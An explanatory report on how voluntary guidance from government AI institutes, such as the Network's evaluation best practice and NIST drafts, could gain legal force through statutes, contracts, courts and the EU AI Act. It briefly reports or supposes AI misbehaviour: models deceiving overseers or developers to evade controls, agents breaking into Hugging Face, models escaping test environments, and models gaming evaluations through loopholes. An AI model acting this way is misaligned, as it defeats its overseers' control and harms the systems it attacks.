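# How advisory guidance from government AI institutes could become legally binding

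## What AI institutes publish and what it means for a text to bind

AI institutes are government bodies that test advanced AI systems and publish technical guidance on them, usually without any power to regulate. The UK set up the first in November 2023, and some ten other countries have followed. Their guidance covers matters such as how to measure what a model can do, and no company has to follow it. The guidance can become binding without any change to its text. A legislature can refer to it in a statute, a government can write it into purchasing contracts, a court can treat it as a description of careful conduct, and states can refer to it in a treaty.

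The institutes have little power of their own. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, note that the UK's AI Security Institute cannot compel a company to hand over a model for testing and relies on developers' goodwill. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists the lack of statutory powers of access among ten gaps in the British approach. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), the institute proposes to work with companies on best practice that could later feed into formal technical standards. It says it is "not seeking to mandate requirements for frontier developers", the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models.

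Its American counterpart, which began as the US AI Safety Institute, belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement laboratory. In June 2025 the Secretary of Commerce, Howard Lutnick, re-established it as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the name on most of its publications so far. In 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, in line with the federal government's wider switch from "artificial intelligence" to "super intelligence", which Terrill (2026) reports in *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon*. Its mandate, set out in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, consists largely of voluntary instruments: guidelines, help for industry in developing voluntary standards, and voluntary testing agreements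 with developers. It must also represent the US abroad to "guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments", so it is unlikely to support a foreign legislature that wants to make the institute's guidance compulsory.

Both institutes belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network). It dates from November 2024 and has ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US. It was called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes until December 2025. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* announced that the members, meeting in San Diego that month, had dropped "safety" from the name and made the UK coordinator.

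### What researchers expected of the institutes

Before the Network existed, researchers had proposed that institutes contribute their knowledge to formal standards. Standards bodies adopt these technical texts by consensus, mostly among companies. Fort (2024), in *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards*, argued that institutes suit this work because they employ technical experts inside government, already cooperate across borders and can bring together a country's AI companies and researchers. Standards are also mostly voluntary, but Fort pointed out that their criteria can become binding if policymakers refer to them in regulation.

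The existing process for setting standards was slow. ISO and IEC, the two largest international standards bodies, run a joint committee on AI, and their standards typically come up for revision every five years. People also have to pay to read most of them, which is awkward for texts that a law might one day require people to follow.

Fort compared three possible groupings of countries by speed, legitimacy and expertise. Fort rated a club of the eleven signatories of the Seoul Declaration, a 2024 statement on AI safety, high on speed and expertise but low on legitimacy. A worldwide forum with the membership of the ISO/IEC committee got the opposite ratings. Fort rated a group built around the US and China medium on speed and legitimacy and high on expertise. Fort thought the three could operate at the same time, each for the standards it suited.

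The Network comes closest to the club. Nine of its ten members signed the Seoul Declaration, all but Kenya. Germany and Italy also signed but have no seat of their own in the Network. Fort's example of a standard such a club could write was a set of safety thresholds, meaning levels of capability or risk that a model must not exceed. The Network has agreed on methods of measurement but has not written any thresholds.

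*Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) divides standardisation into a development stage, in which experts draft guidelines, and a setting stage, in which organisations turn them into "actionable, often enforceable rules". The Network's output belongs to the development stage.

### The Network's first best practice document

After San Diego, the members published eight points of agreement in the AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* (February 2026). They agreed, for example, that evaluators should state their objectives in advance and describe their methods well enough for others to repeat the work. The full guidance followed in July. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) presents it as the Network's first best practice document.

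*Best Practice*, published by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, is a twenty-page document on automated evaluations of language models. In these evaluations, evaluators give a model a fixed set of questions or tasks, and software, often another language model, grades the answers. The document is written for third-party evaluators, meaning outside organisations that test models for governments or businesses, and not for developers.

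It describes the evaluator's steps in order. The evaluator first states the purpose of the test and defines the "construct", the specific ability being measured, such as answering graduate-level science questions. The evaluator then surveys existing public tests, checks that a test is neither too easy nor too hard to tell models apart, and considers whether its questions may have been in the model's training data. Next, the evaluator writes a protocol that fixes the prompts, settings and scoring. The following step is capability elicitation, which means getting the model to show abilities that it has but does not display under default settings. Finally, the evaluator runs the test, keeps full logs and looks for errors, including cases where the model scored well by finding a loophole instead of solving the task.

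A good deal lies outside its scope:

- red-teaming, in which testers try to break a model's safeguards
- evaluations of agents, systems that use tools and carry out long tasks
- assessments that need expert knowledge of a specialised field
- propensity tests, which measure how a model tends to behave rather than what it can do
- studies of human uplift, which measure how much AI help improves a person's performance
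- open-world evaluations, a new field
- how to build new evaluations, and how to interpret results

The last exclusion matters most for a legislator, because a law that made the whole document compulsory would require companies to test carefully but still let them release the model whatever the score.

The document also relies on an American draft, NIST AI 800-2, which was published on 30 January 2026 and was open for comment until 31 March. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, as the draft is titled, describes its contents as preliminary best practices and its audience as technical staff at deployers, developers and third-party evaluators. Unlike the Network's text, it therefore addresses developers. It also has a part on analysing and reporting results. The Network's document refers readers to the draft about ten times, often for the detail behind a recommendation.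 NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) says that the Network's early consensus reflected much of CAISI's own work, including the draft. In early December 2026, NIST's list of CAISI's news and publications still showed no final version. Anyone who made the Network's document binding would therefore have to decide how to treat a second text that is unfinished and controlled by one member.

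The Network intends its next guidance to cover agents. In the US, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) invites comments on a draft on uplift studies from 24 November 2026 to 22 February 2027.

### From "should" to a duty

Almost every instruction in the Network's document contains the word "should", and many leave the decision to the evaluator. That suits advice to professionals, but an inspector needs something to check, and the recommendations are far from providing it, as three of them show.

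The Network, for example, recommends splitting test questions into three separate sets: two to five questions for first experiments, 70–80% of the questions for tuning prompts and 20–30% for the reported score. Evaluators who tune their prompts on the same questions that produce the final score will get an inflated result. On a test of 500 questions, the recommended split means holding back roughly 100 to 150. But the advice applies only "where possible", and a footnote calls the percentages a rule of thumb, since the absolute size of the sets usually matters more than the share. An inspector who found 250 questions held back could not call it a breach, but could check whether the sets overlap. A workable duty might bar developers from counting any question used for tuning towards the reported score, and require them to keep a list of both sets.

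The advice on the number of questions is looser still. Evaluators should try to balance statistical power, the chance that a test detects a real difference, against cost. If a model answers about half of 100 independent questions correctly, its true success rate could be about ten percentage points higher or lower at the usual 95% confidence level. With 1,000 questions, the margin falls to about three points. The document sets no maximum margin, so almost any number of questions satisfies it. A legislator would have to set one, and a maximum of five points, for instance, would require about 385 questions.

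Evaluators should also document whether a model's safeguards were on or off during the test, and justify the choice. A statute could already require the documentation, because it is easy to check whether a record exists. Requiring a justification is harder, because somebody needs the authority to read it and reject it. The same problem arises with texts already worded as requirements. According to a footnote in the Network's document, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires evaluations to demonstrate validity and reproducibility, but someone still has to decide what counts as a demonstration.

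### Degrees of legal force

A text has legal force when a court or public authority can impose a consequence for ignoring it. The consequence can be slight or severe. In a hypothetical case, a developer tests how well a new model can break into computers. The developer ignores the elicitation advice, uses one prompt, leaves the safeguards on so that the model refuses many of the tasks, and reports a score of 15%. After release, outsiders with better prompts get 60% from the same model, and one of them uses it to break into a hospital's network.

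| Force of the elicitation advice | What the developer faces for ignoring it | Who has to prove what |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | Nobody has to prove anything |
| Evidence in court | The hospital sues and cites the advice to show that the testing was careless | The hospital must prove negligence; the developer may answer that its own method was reasonable |
| Affirmative defence | The developer cannot use a defence that was open to companies that followed the advice | A developer that claims the defence must prove that it followed the advice |
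| Presumption of conformity | The developer must satisfy the regulator in some other way that it met a general legal duty to test properly | For a developer that followed the advice, the regulator must prove that the testing still fell short |
| Contract term | A customer may withhold payment, end the contract or claim damages | The customer must prove the breach |
| Direct duty | The regulator may impose a fine or order the developer to stop | The regulator must prove that the developer did not follow the advice |

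A court decides whether someone was negligent by asking what a reasonable person or firm would have done. This is the standard of care, and published guidance can help the court determine it. In the hospital's case, the Network's document would be useful evidence, but the developer could challenge it by replying that it was written for outside evaluators and that half of its sentences leave the choice to the tester.

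An affirmative defence and a presumption of conformity both give an advantage to companies that follow a text, while leaving others free to use another method. A developer can use the defence only after someone brings a claim, and it carries the burden of proof. The presumption applies as soon as a regulator examines the company, and it puts that burden on the regulator. For a company with many products and a cautious legal department, these advantages are often reason enough to follow a "voluntary" text exactly.

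The later degrees in the table do not always have heavier consequences than the earlier ones. A contract binds only those who sign it, but losing a very large customer may hurt a developer more than a modest fine. The degrees also differ in how precise the wording must be. A court that weighs guidance as evidence can work with "where possible", because it has to judge the circumstances anyway. A fine for breaking a direct duty needs wording that told the company beforehand what it had to do. As worded, the Network's document could serve as evidence today but would need redrafting before it could support a penalty.

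### Which version binds

A reference clause gives an outside text its legal effect. It is a provision in a law, contract or treaty that cites the text and sets out the legal consequences. That effect depends largely on the verb in the clause. A company can meet a duty to "consider" guidance by writing a memo explaining why it rejected the guidance, but that memo would not meet a duty to "comply with" it.

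The clause also has to specify which version applies. A static reference covers one dated version, such as the January 2026 draft of NIST AI 800-2. A dynamic reference automatically includes later versions, usually through words such as "as amended".

With a static reference, the legislature knows what it has enacted and companies know what they must do, but the text becomes outdated. A law that incorporated only the Network's July document would still contain nothing specific about agents after the Network had published its practices for them. To keep the law current, the legislature would have to amend it after every revision.

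A dynamic reference keeps the law current as the guidance changes, but it weakens democratic control. An institute's staff could then change companies' legal duties without a vote, and for a Network text, other countries' governments would hold part of that power. Many constitutions limit how far a legislature may delegate its work in this way. A common compromise lets a domestic agency adopt each new version after a consultation, which takes longer than an automatic update but much less time than a new statute.

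A dynamic reference would probably also change the guidance. When CAISI asks for comments on a draft today, a company that dislikes a sentence can ignore it after publication. If every sentence became law on publication, companies would fight over the wording, and CAISI might well limit itself to advice that nobody objects to.

### Pressure without a rule

A text has de facto force when companies follow it because somebody with power over them wants them to, even though no rule requires it. In the invented case, a government that is a major customer of the developer might say it would like the test repeated with proper elicitation. The developer would probably repeat it, although no court could punish a refusal. If the government then wrote the demand into its next contract with the developer, the advice would gain legal force as a contract term.

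De facto force can take hold within days and reach companies that no statute covers. But unlike with a rule, the criteria are often unpublished, there is no decision to appeal, and the pressure may end when the minister who applied it leaves office. De facto force also depends on whether the company or the government needs the other more. Developers hold the power over the UK institute's access to unreleased models, so the institute has to keep their goodwill, an arrangement that Cavanaugh and Camilleri describe as under threat. Legal and de facto force can be hard to tell apart in practice, as in the 2026 US review of models before their release.

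### Four questions to ask of each case

Voluntary texts have gained force in fields as far apart as defence purchasing and nuclear safety. Four questions make such cases comparable.

Guidance may bind every developer above a certain size, only those that sell to a government, or only those that signed an agreement to follow it. The Network's document is addressed to evaluators, so to reach developers, a law would have to apply it to their in-house testing or require them to hire evaluators who follow it.

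The consequences of not complying with a text depend on the size of the penalty and on who can impose it. A large fine has little effect if the regulator has no staff who can read an evaluation log, and losing a legal defence matters little to a company that nobody sues.

Whether later versions of the text bind automatically matters more in AI than in most fields, because the systems being tested change within months. By July, a longer document had replaced the February list of consensus points, and the Network was already planning the next one.

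The time it takes for guidance to become binding matters, because a route that takes fifteen years may produce law that is excellent but covers models nobody uses any more. The Network took twenty months from its founding to produce its first best practice document, which is not binding.

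## Statutes that refer to guidance: California, Texas and Colorado

A legislature can give guidance legal force by naming it in a statute. American states have done this with NIST's texts for years, first in cybersecurity and since 2024 in AI. For AI they usually name the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide that NIST published in 2023 to help organisations find, measure and manage the risks of their AI systems. The legal analyst Thomas Leithauser says that "Congress likes NIST because NIST doesn't issue regulations" (Gross, 2025, *NIST's AI standards eyed as inspiration for federal regulation*).

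### The cybersecurity model

Ohio's Data Protection Act of 2018, which set the pattern for later statutes, gives a business an affirmative defence when people sue it after a data breach and argue that its security was unreasonable. To use the defence, the business must prove that it had a written cybersecurity programme that "reasonably conforms" to one of several listed frameworks, including NIST's Cybersecurity Framework.

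When the publisher of a framework revises it, the Ohio act gives a business one year to bring its programme into line with the revision. NIST can therefore change what a business must do to keep the defence, but the revision cannot expose the business to a fine.

Utah and Connecticut passed similar acts in 2021, Iowa in 2023 and Texas in 2025. The legal protection varies by state. Connecticut protects businesses only from punitive damages (extra money a court can award to punish a defendant), and Texas does the same for businesses with fewer than 250 employees.

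Some legislators want to copy this approach for AI. *Incentives or Obligations*, Fryc's survey for the Future of Privacy Forum, describes bills in Illinois, Maryland and Vermont that would shield AI developers from product liability suits. To qualify, a developer would have to test and audit its system in line with "industry best practices" and send the state attorney general a data sheet covering the system's intended uses, training data, foreseeable risks and red-teaming results.

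### Texas: a defence for companies that follow NIST

The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act took effect on 1 January 2026. It bans developing or using AI with the intent to do certain things, such as encourage self-harm or discriminate unlawfully. Only the attorney general can enforce it, with penalties of up to $200,000 for a violation that the company cannot cure.

A company escapes liability under the act if it discovers its own violation through an internal review and "substantially complies with the most recent version" of NIST's profile for generative AI, a 2024 companion to NIST's framework, or with another "nationally or internationally recognized" risk management framework. The words "most recent version" make the reference to NIST's profile dynamic. Fryc describes the act as incentive-based because a company that complies with NIST's framework or another recognised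 one gains an affirmative defence, but the act's wording is narrower than that summary.

The defence adds little to the others in the same list. Texas also excuses a company that finds the violation through testing, including red-teaming, or through outside feedback, whether or not it follows any framework. NIST's text therefore matters only to a company that found the violation through some other kind of internal review. Most of the bans also require intent, so a company that made an honest mistake usually hasn't broken them and needs no defence. A frontier developer faces no penalty for ignoring the NIST profile, and the Texas clause gives it little reason to change how it tests models.

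### Colorado: a duty that never took effect

Colorado's 2024 AI Act required deployers to run a risk management programme. Deployers were companies that used "high-risk" AI systems for important decisions about people, such as hiring or lending. In the text that FindLaw reproduces, the programme "must be reasonable considering" the guidance in the "latest version" of NIST's framework, in the international standard ISO/IEC 42001 or in another recognised framework at least as strict as the act.

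Like any duty to "consider" guidance, this one left deployers free to depart from NIST's framework for good reasons. The act used stronger wording for its affirmative defence. According to IRMI, a publisher on insurance and risk, a company that had found and fixed its own violation also had to be "otherwise in compliance with" one of the frameworks to use the defence. The attorney general could designate further frameworks for this purpose without a new statute.

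None of this took effect. The legislature postponed the start of the act from February to 30 June 2026, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape*, and on 14 May 2026 Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189. From 1 January 2027, the new act will govern automated tools that materially influence decisions about consumers. Developers must give deployers technical documentation. Deployers must tell consumers that they use such a tool, explain an unfavourable decision within 30 days and offer a human review where that is commercially reasonable. The duties in the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) do not refer to any NIST or ISO framework.

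Colorado's new act dropped the reference to guidance because it dropped the duty that the reference was part of. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) explains that the new act removes the requirements for risk management and impact assessments. Polis had complained of a "complex compliance regime" when he signed the original act, and industry had strongly opposed it. Then x.AI sued in federal court to stop enforcement, and the attorney general agreed to delay it. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) also points to the Trump administration's efforts to override state AI laws and the EU's decision to delay parts of its own AI Act.

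Even Robert Rodriguez, who sponsored the 2024 act, had second thoughts about it. "It was pretty aggressive," he says in CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026). The state's branch of the American Civil Liberties Union and the Colorado Technology Association both testified for the replacement, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary For SB26-189* (2026).

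The objections in these accounts concern the cost of the programmes and assessments, and nobody seems to have objected to NIST's text itself. But the framework's good reputation did not save the clause. When an institute's guidance becomes part of a contested duty, the guidance can lose its legal force for reasons unrelated to its quality.

### California: a framework that the company writes itself

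California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has applied since 1 January 2026. Most of its duties fall on "large frontier developers", companies with revenue above $500 million in the previous year that train models using more than 10^26 computational operations (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025, *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*). Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* points out that the act in effect sets a national standard, because most major AI companies operate in California.

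California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, as reproduced by Public.Law, requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a frontier AI framework. The framework must describe how the developer approaches ten matters, including its thresholds for dangerous capabilities, its use of outside evaluators and the security of its model weights. The first matter listed is "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices".

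On its own, that item requires only a description. A company could probably meet the duty by writing that it has looked at the Network's best practice document and prefers its own methods. The act does not define the item's terms, so a company could also argue that they do not cover the document. The document is not a formal standard, and it is not the product of a consensus among companies, since government bodies wrote it.

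The words "comply with" have more force. If a company promises in its framework that its evaluators will exclude from the reported score any questions used to tune prompts, as the Network recommends, the recommendation becomes a duty for that company without the legislature having to redraft the guidance. If the company then "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework", the attorney general can sue for a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation under *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* (Public.Law).

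The company also decides whether its promise makes a static or a dynamic reference to the guidance. It can withdraw the promise if it publishes the changed framework and a justification within 30 days. A separate provision bans materially false or misleading statements about compliance with the framework, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. The company therefore takes a legal risk if it advertises that it follows an institute's guidance and then does not.

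### California: how federal guidance on incident reports could bind

SB 53 also contains a reference clause that could make a government guidance document enforceable in the ordinary sense, but only on the reporting of "critical safety incidents". Section 22757.13, in the text that Counsel Stack provides, requires a frontier developer to report such an incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

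Subdivisions (h) to (j) allow a developer to follow a federal text instead:

1. The office "may adopt regulations designating one or more federal laws, regulations, or guidance documents". A document qualifies if its standards for reporting incidents are "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" California's and if its purpose is to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk. It does not have to require reports to California.
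2. A developer that wants to use the designated document declares this to the office.
3. From then on, the law treats the developer as "deemed in compliance" with California's reporting rules to the extent that it meets the document's standards.
4. If the developer fails to meet them, the failure "shall constitute a violation of this chapter".
5. The arrangement ends when the developer withdraws its declaration or the office revokes the designation. The office must revoke it once the document no longer meets the conditions.

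Singer and Phillips-Robins call this a "novel mechanism" for deferring to federal rules. It is mainly meant to spare companies from reporting the same incident twice. But because the list includes guidance documents, a company could face a state penalty for not following federal guidance that is only advisory under federal law.

In a hypothetical case, CAISI publishes a guide that recommends reporting serious incidents within 72 hours. The Office of Emergency Services then designates the guide by regulation, and a developer with $2 billion in revenue declares that it will follow it. On 10 January the developer discovers that one of its models has deceived its overseers in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. It reports this on 20 January, which is within California's ordinary 15-day deadline but seven days after the guide's. The developer has therefore violated state law, and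 the attorney general can sue for up to $1 million, depending on the violation's severity.

The developer might reply that it still reported within 15 days, but step 4 seems to rule that answer out. A smaller developer could also make the declaration and commit the violation, but the penalty section applies only to large frontier developers.

The example also shows why the clause may see little use. A company gains nothing from swapping a 15-day deadline for a 72-hour one unless it already has to send the federal report or wants to for other reasons. The clause works best for a document that closely matches California's rules, which adds little to what the state already requires.

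Cal OES's page for submitting reports, *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, listed no designated document in August 2026, and the office does not appear to have designated one since. There may be no suitable document, because CAISI's recent drafts cover model testing, not incident reporting. The Network's document could not qualify because it is not a federal text and does not cover incident reporting.

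The definition of an incident limits the clause further. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee recorded in September 2025 that amendments made before SB 53 passed had narrowed some categories to incidents that actually cause harm. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 did not cover the break-in. Even if a federal guide had been designated, state law would still not have required a report of the break-in unless the guide defined incidents more broadly than the act does.

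The clauses in the four states give different answers to the questions of who must obey, what happens otherwise, which version counts and how long the change took:

| Clause | Who must follow the text | Consequence of ignoring it | Later versions | Time from guidance to legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ohio, 2018 | Nobody, but any business may do so to gain the defence | No special defence after a data breach | Included, with a year to adapt | Under five years |
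| Texas, 2025 | Nobody, but companies may do so to gain the defence | One fewer defence against the attorney general | Included at once | About 18 months |
| Colorado, 2024 | Deployers of high-risk systems had to consider it | A suit by the attorney general | Included at once | Never took effect |
| California, company framework | Large frontier developers that promise to follow it | Up to $1 million per violation | As the company's framework provides | As soon as a company makes the promise |
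| California, incident reports | Frontier developers that choose a designated document | A violation, with up to $1 million for large developers | Not settled in the act | No apparent designation after eleven months |

### New York, Illinois and Montana

New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025. According to Fryc, it requires developers to disclose how they "handle" incorporating outside standards, much as California does. Illinois followed in 2026 with SB 315. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares the two acts with California's. The New York and Illinois acts both require incident reports within 72 hours and allow penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations. The New York act also lets the state write implementing rules, which could make its general terms more specific.

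Illinois goes further than the other two states by requiring large frontier developers to undergo independent audits. If the commitments in a company's framework are vague, auditors may well turn to published guidance on evaluation, even if the act does not refer to it.

Montana's SB 212 is narrower. It applies to deployers that use AI in critical infrastructure, and Fryc reports that they must have a risk management framework that takes outside standards into account.

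Some bills pending when Fryc wrote had stronger clauses. Under Washington's HB 2157, a company that followed NIST's framework or ISO/IEC 42001 would be presumed to conform to the act. New York's S 1169 would require a risk management policy that conforms to NIST's framework or to another standard the state attorney general chooses. Most of the other bills don't specify who decides whether a framework counts as "recognised", so a company may learn only in court whether the framework it followed qualifies.

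### Which version American law allows

Federal agencies can make an outside text binding through "incorporation by reference", which means citing the text in a regulation instead of reprinting it. The rules in part 51 of title 1 of the Code of Federal Regulations allow only static references. The Director of the Federal Register approves one particular edition, and the agency has to amend its regulation to adopt a later one. The Director also presumes that an agency should not incorporate its own publications. CAISI is part of the Department of Commerce, so if Congress let the department regulate AI developers, it might have to write CAISI's recommendations out as its own rules.

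These restrictions apply to agencies, not to Congress. In *United States v. Sharpnack* (1958), the Supreme Court upheld a federal statute that automatically adopts each state's current criminal law for federal land within that state. Congress can therefore use some dynamic references, but the state laws in that case were passed by elected legislatures, unlike an institute's guidance.

State constitutions are often stricter about delegation. Many state courts accept a statute that adopts an existing outside text but object when it also adopts future versions. In *State v. Dougall* (1977), for example, Washington's Supreme Court struck down a provision that allowed substances to become illegal in the state after federal officials listed them. Courts differ by state, but they tend to be most suspicious when the outside text leads directly to punishment.

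The "latest version" clauses in Texas and Colorado carry less of this risk than a direct duty to follow the framework would. In Texas, a new edition of NIST's framework can change the conditions for a defence, but it cannot create a new violation. Colorado required deployers to act reasonably in light of the framework and allowed them to choose a different one. A statute that fined companies for departing from NIST's latest guidance would be much easier to challenge.

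California's clause on incident reports has two protections of its own. A state office must designate the document by regulation, after a public comment period, and each developer must choose to follow it. SB 53 does not settle whether a designation can cover later editions, but California regulations usually incorporate a specific edition. For instance, the Office of Administrative Law's *2026 Notice Register No. 16 Z* (2026) includes a rule that incorporates the 2026–27 edition of an audit guide for schools. If the Office of Emergency Services followed that practice and CAISI later shortened its deadline from 72 to 48 hours, the 72-hour version would remain in force until the office adopted a new regulation. If CAISI instead relaxed its current guidance to 30 days, the office might have to revoke the designation, because the guidance would no longer be as strict as state law.

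### Whether vague clauses bind anyone

A clause that asks companies how they incorporate "best practices" can seem to require little, and the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation makes this criticism of SB 53. In *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), it argues that a federal law should let agencies start a formal process to set standards and then hold companies to them. The group also says SB 53 "lacks updateability". The act provides for an annual report on whether its definitions are out of date, but the report does not change them.

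The objection holds for the phrase "best practices", which does not identify a text. A developer can satisfy the clause by describing practices it chose itself. The objection is weaker against SB 53 as a whole, because the act makes the company's published framework enforceable. If the company writes a precise commitment based on guidance into that framework, breaking it can lead to a penalty, whether or not the legislature knew of the guidance.

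However, that gives companies a reason to be vague. A promise to run 1,000 test questions is much easier to break than a promise of "appropriate" testing, so the most careful company may take on the greatest legal risk. Publication reduces this problem somewhat, because customers, journalists and rival companies can compare the frameworks and put pressure on developers, but they cannot impose fines.

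Supporters of SB 53 accept some vagueness in exchange for flexibility. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. Ziosi's *Trust but Verify* (2026) presents the act as a way to gather evidence, in which companies design their own practices and disclose the evidence for them, and government bodies check the companies' claims. On this view, governments can impose detailed duties once they know which practices work.

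California may already be moving to that stage. After several incidents in which AI models escaped their test environments, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new safety plans, reviving parts of a bill he had vetoed in 2024, according to LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The resulting report came out in November 2026. It recommends that the state rather than companies set baseline standards, and that companies undergo independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

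Newsom has also signed SB 813, which sets up a framework for independent organisations that assess AI systems, and AB 1405, which creates a state register of AI auditors. Neither makes an institute's guidance compulsory, but guidance from NIST and the Network would be an obvious starting point for a state that wants to set baseline standards for testing. The state could copy what it needed into its own rules. This would avoid the problem of delegation, but, as with a static reference, the rules would not change when the guidance was updated.

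### The threat of federal preemption

Congress can preempt, or override, state laws. In 2025 a budget bill contained a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes a December 2025 executive order from the Trump administration that set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and outlined limits on federal funding for states with "onerous" ones. In March 2026, the White House recommended that Congress pass a light federal law that would preempt burdensome state laws.

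An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so the task force has to persuade a court that a particular law violates the Constitution or conflicts with federal law. But Colorado's experience suggests that a legislature may retreat before a court rules, especially when a company is already suing and local businesses want changes.

A more direct threat is the draft Great American AI Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released for discussion in June 2026. It would prohibit states for three years from enforcing laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. The Future of Privacy Forum expects it to affect the frontier acts of California, New York and Illinois most. States could still enforce laws on how companies use AI after its release and laws of general application, such as ordinary negligence law. The forum warns that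 many statutes cover both development and use, so courts would have to decide which provisions regulate development.

The same draft would give CAISI a role that no state can give it. Developers would have to report critical safety incidents to the institute within the same 15-day and 24-hour limits as in California, and violations could cost up to $1 million a day. The institute's director could order extra audits, and the Secretary of Commerce could issue rules to implement the duties. The draft relies on frameworks that companies write themselves, so it would not make CAISI's testing guidance compulsory. But the secretary could use those rules to turn parts of the guidance into federal law without another act of Congress.

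If Congress passed the reporting duty without preemption, California's office could consider designating the federal law under SB 53. It would have to decide whether the federal rules were "substantially equivalent" to California's, because the two define an incident differently. The federal draft's definition is broader because it does not require actual harm, but it leaves out cases in which a model deceives its developer to evade controls.

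## The EU code of practice for general-purpose AI

The EU's AI Act puts duties on companies that offer general-purpose AI models in the EU, wherever they have their headquarters. A voluntary code of practice describes how they can meet those duties. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computational operations, a tenth of the threshold in California's SB 53. Providers of such models must evaluate them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft.

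SB 53 leaves each company to design its own safety framework. Signatories of the EU code also write frameworks, but they follow a common text, so one sentence about testing in that text applies to all of them.

### How the act gives the code legal effect

Article 53(4) of the act allows a provider to rely on a code of practice to demonstrate compliance until the EU publishes a harmonised standard, and Article 55(2) does the same for models with systemic risk. A provider that follows neither a code nor a standard must show "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the European Commission then assesses. A company may therefore refuse to sign the code. In its 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models, the Commission suggests that such a company compare its own measures with the code's in a gap analysis, and warns it to expect more requests for information and for access to its models.

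Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a company that intentionally or negligently infringes the act up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It cannot fine a company simply for breaking the code. When it sets the amount, it must take into account the commitments that the company made under a code, but the article does not specify whether they should raise or lower the fine. Signatories presumably hope for a lower fine, but a public promise that a company then ignored could just as well count as evidence of negligence.

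Article 56 requires the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, to encourage and facilitate the drafting of a code, "taking into account international approaches" (as reproduced in INNOQ's *Article 56*). The Commission then hears from the AI Board, which represents the member states, and assesses whether the code covers the duties in Articles 53 and 55.

Until July 2026, the AI Act let the Commission approve a code by implementing act and "give it a general validity within the Union", according to the Future of Life Institute's copy of the original article. An implementing act is a binding measure that the Commission adopts after a committee of member states has voted on it. The Act did not define "general validity". The phrase could have meant that the code would apply to companies that had not signed it. But EU data protection law uses the same phrase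 for codes that remain voluntary, so it may have meant only that authorities in every member state had to recognise the code.

The European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation of 8 July that amends the AI Act, removed the Commission's power to formally approve codes of practice. The Commission does not appear to have used this power. The stated reason for removing it is that codes "have limited legal effect" and give no presumption of conformity, so they do not need formal approval. Article 53(4) still mentions an "approved" code, which presumably now means one that the Commission has assessed as adequate. The recital that explains the change also refers to Article 54(2), which is about companies' representatives in the EU. This must be a mistake for Article 55(2).

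The Commission could still bind every provider. Under Article 56(9), it may set common rules by implementing act if a code is not ready in time or the AI Office finds it inadequate. The Commission has assessed the present code as adequate, so it would have to reverse that assessment before using this power.

### Harmonised standards and common specifications

A harmonised standard gives companies more protection than a code. European standards bodies, chiefly CEN and CENELEC, write it at the Commission's request, and the Commission publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. Under Article 40, a company that follows the standard is then presumed to comply with the requirements the standard covers. A signatory of the code can present the code as its way of complying, but the Commission can disagree without having to rebut a presumption.

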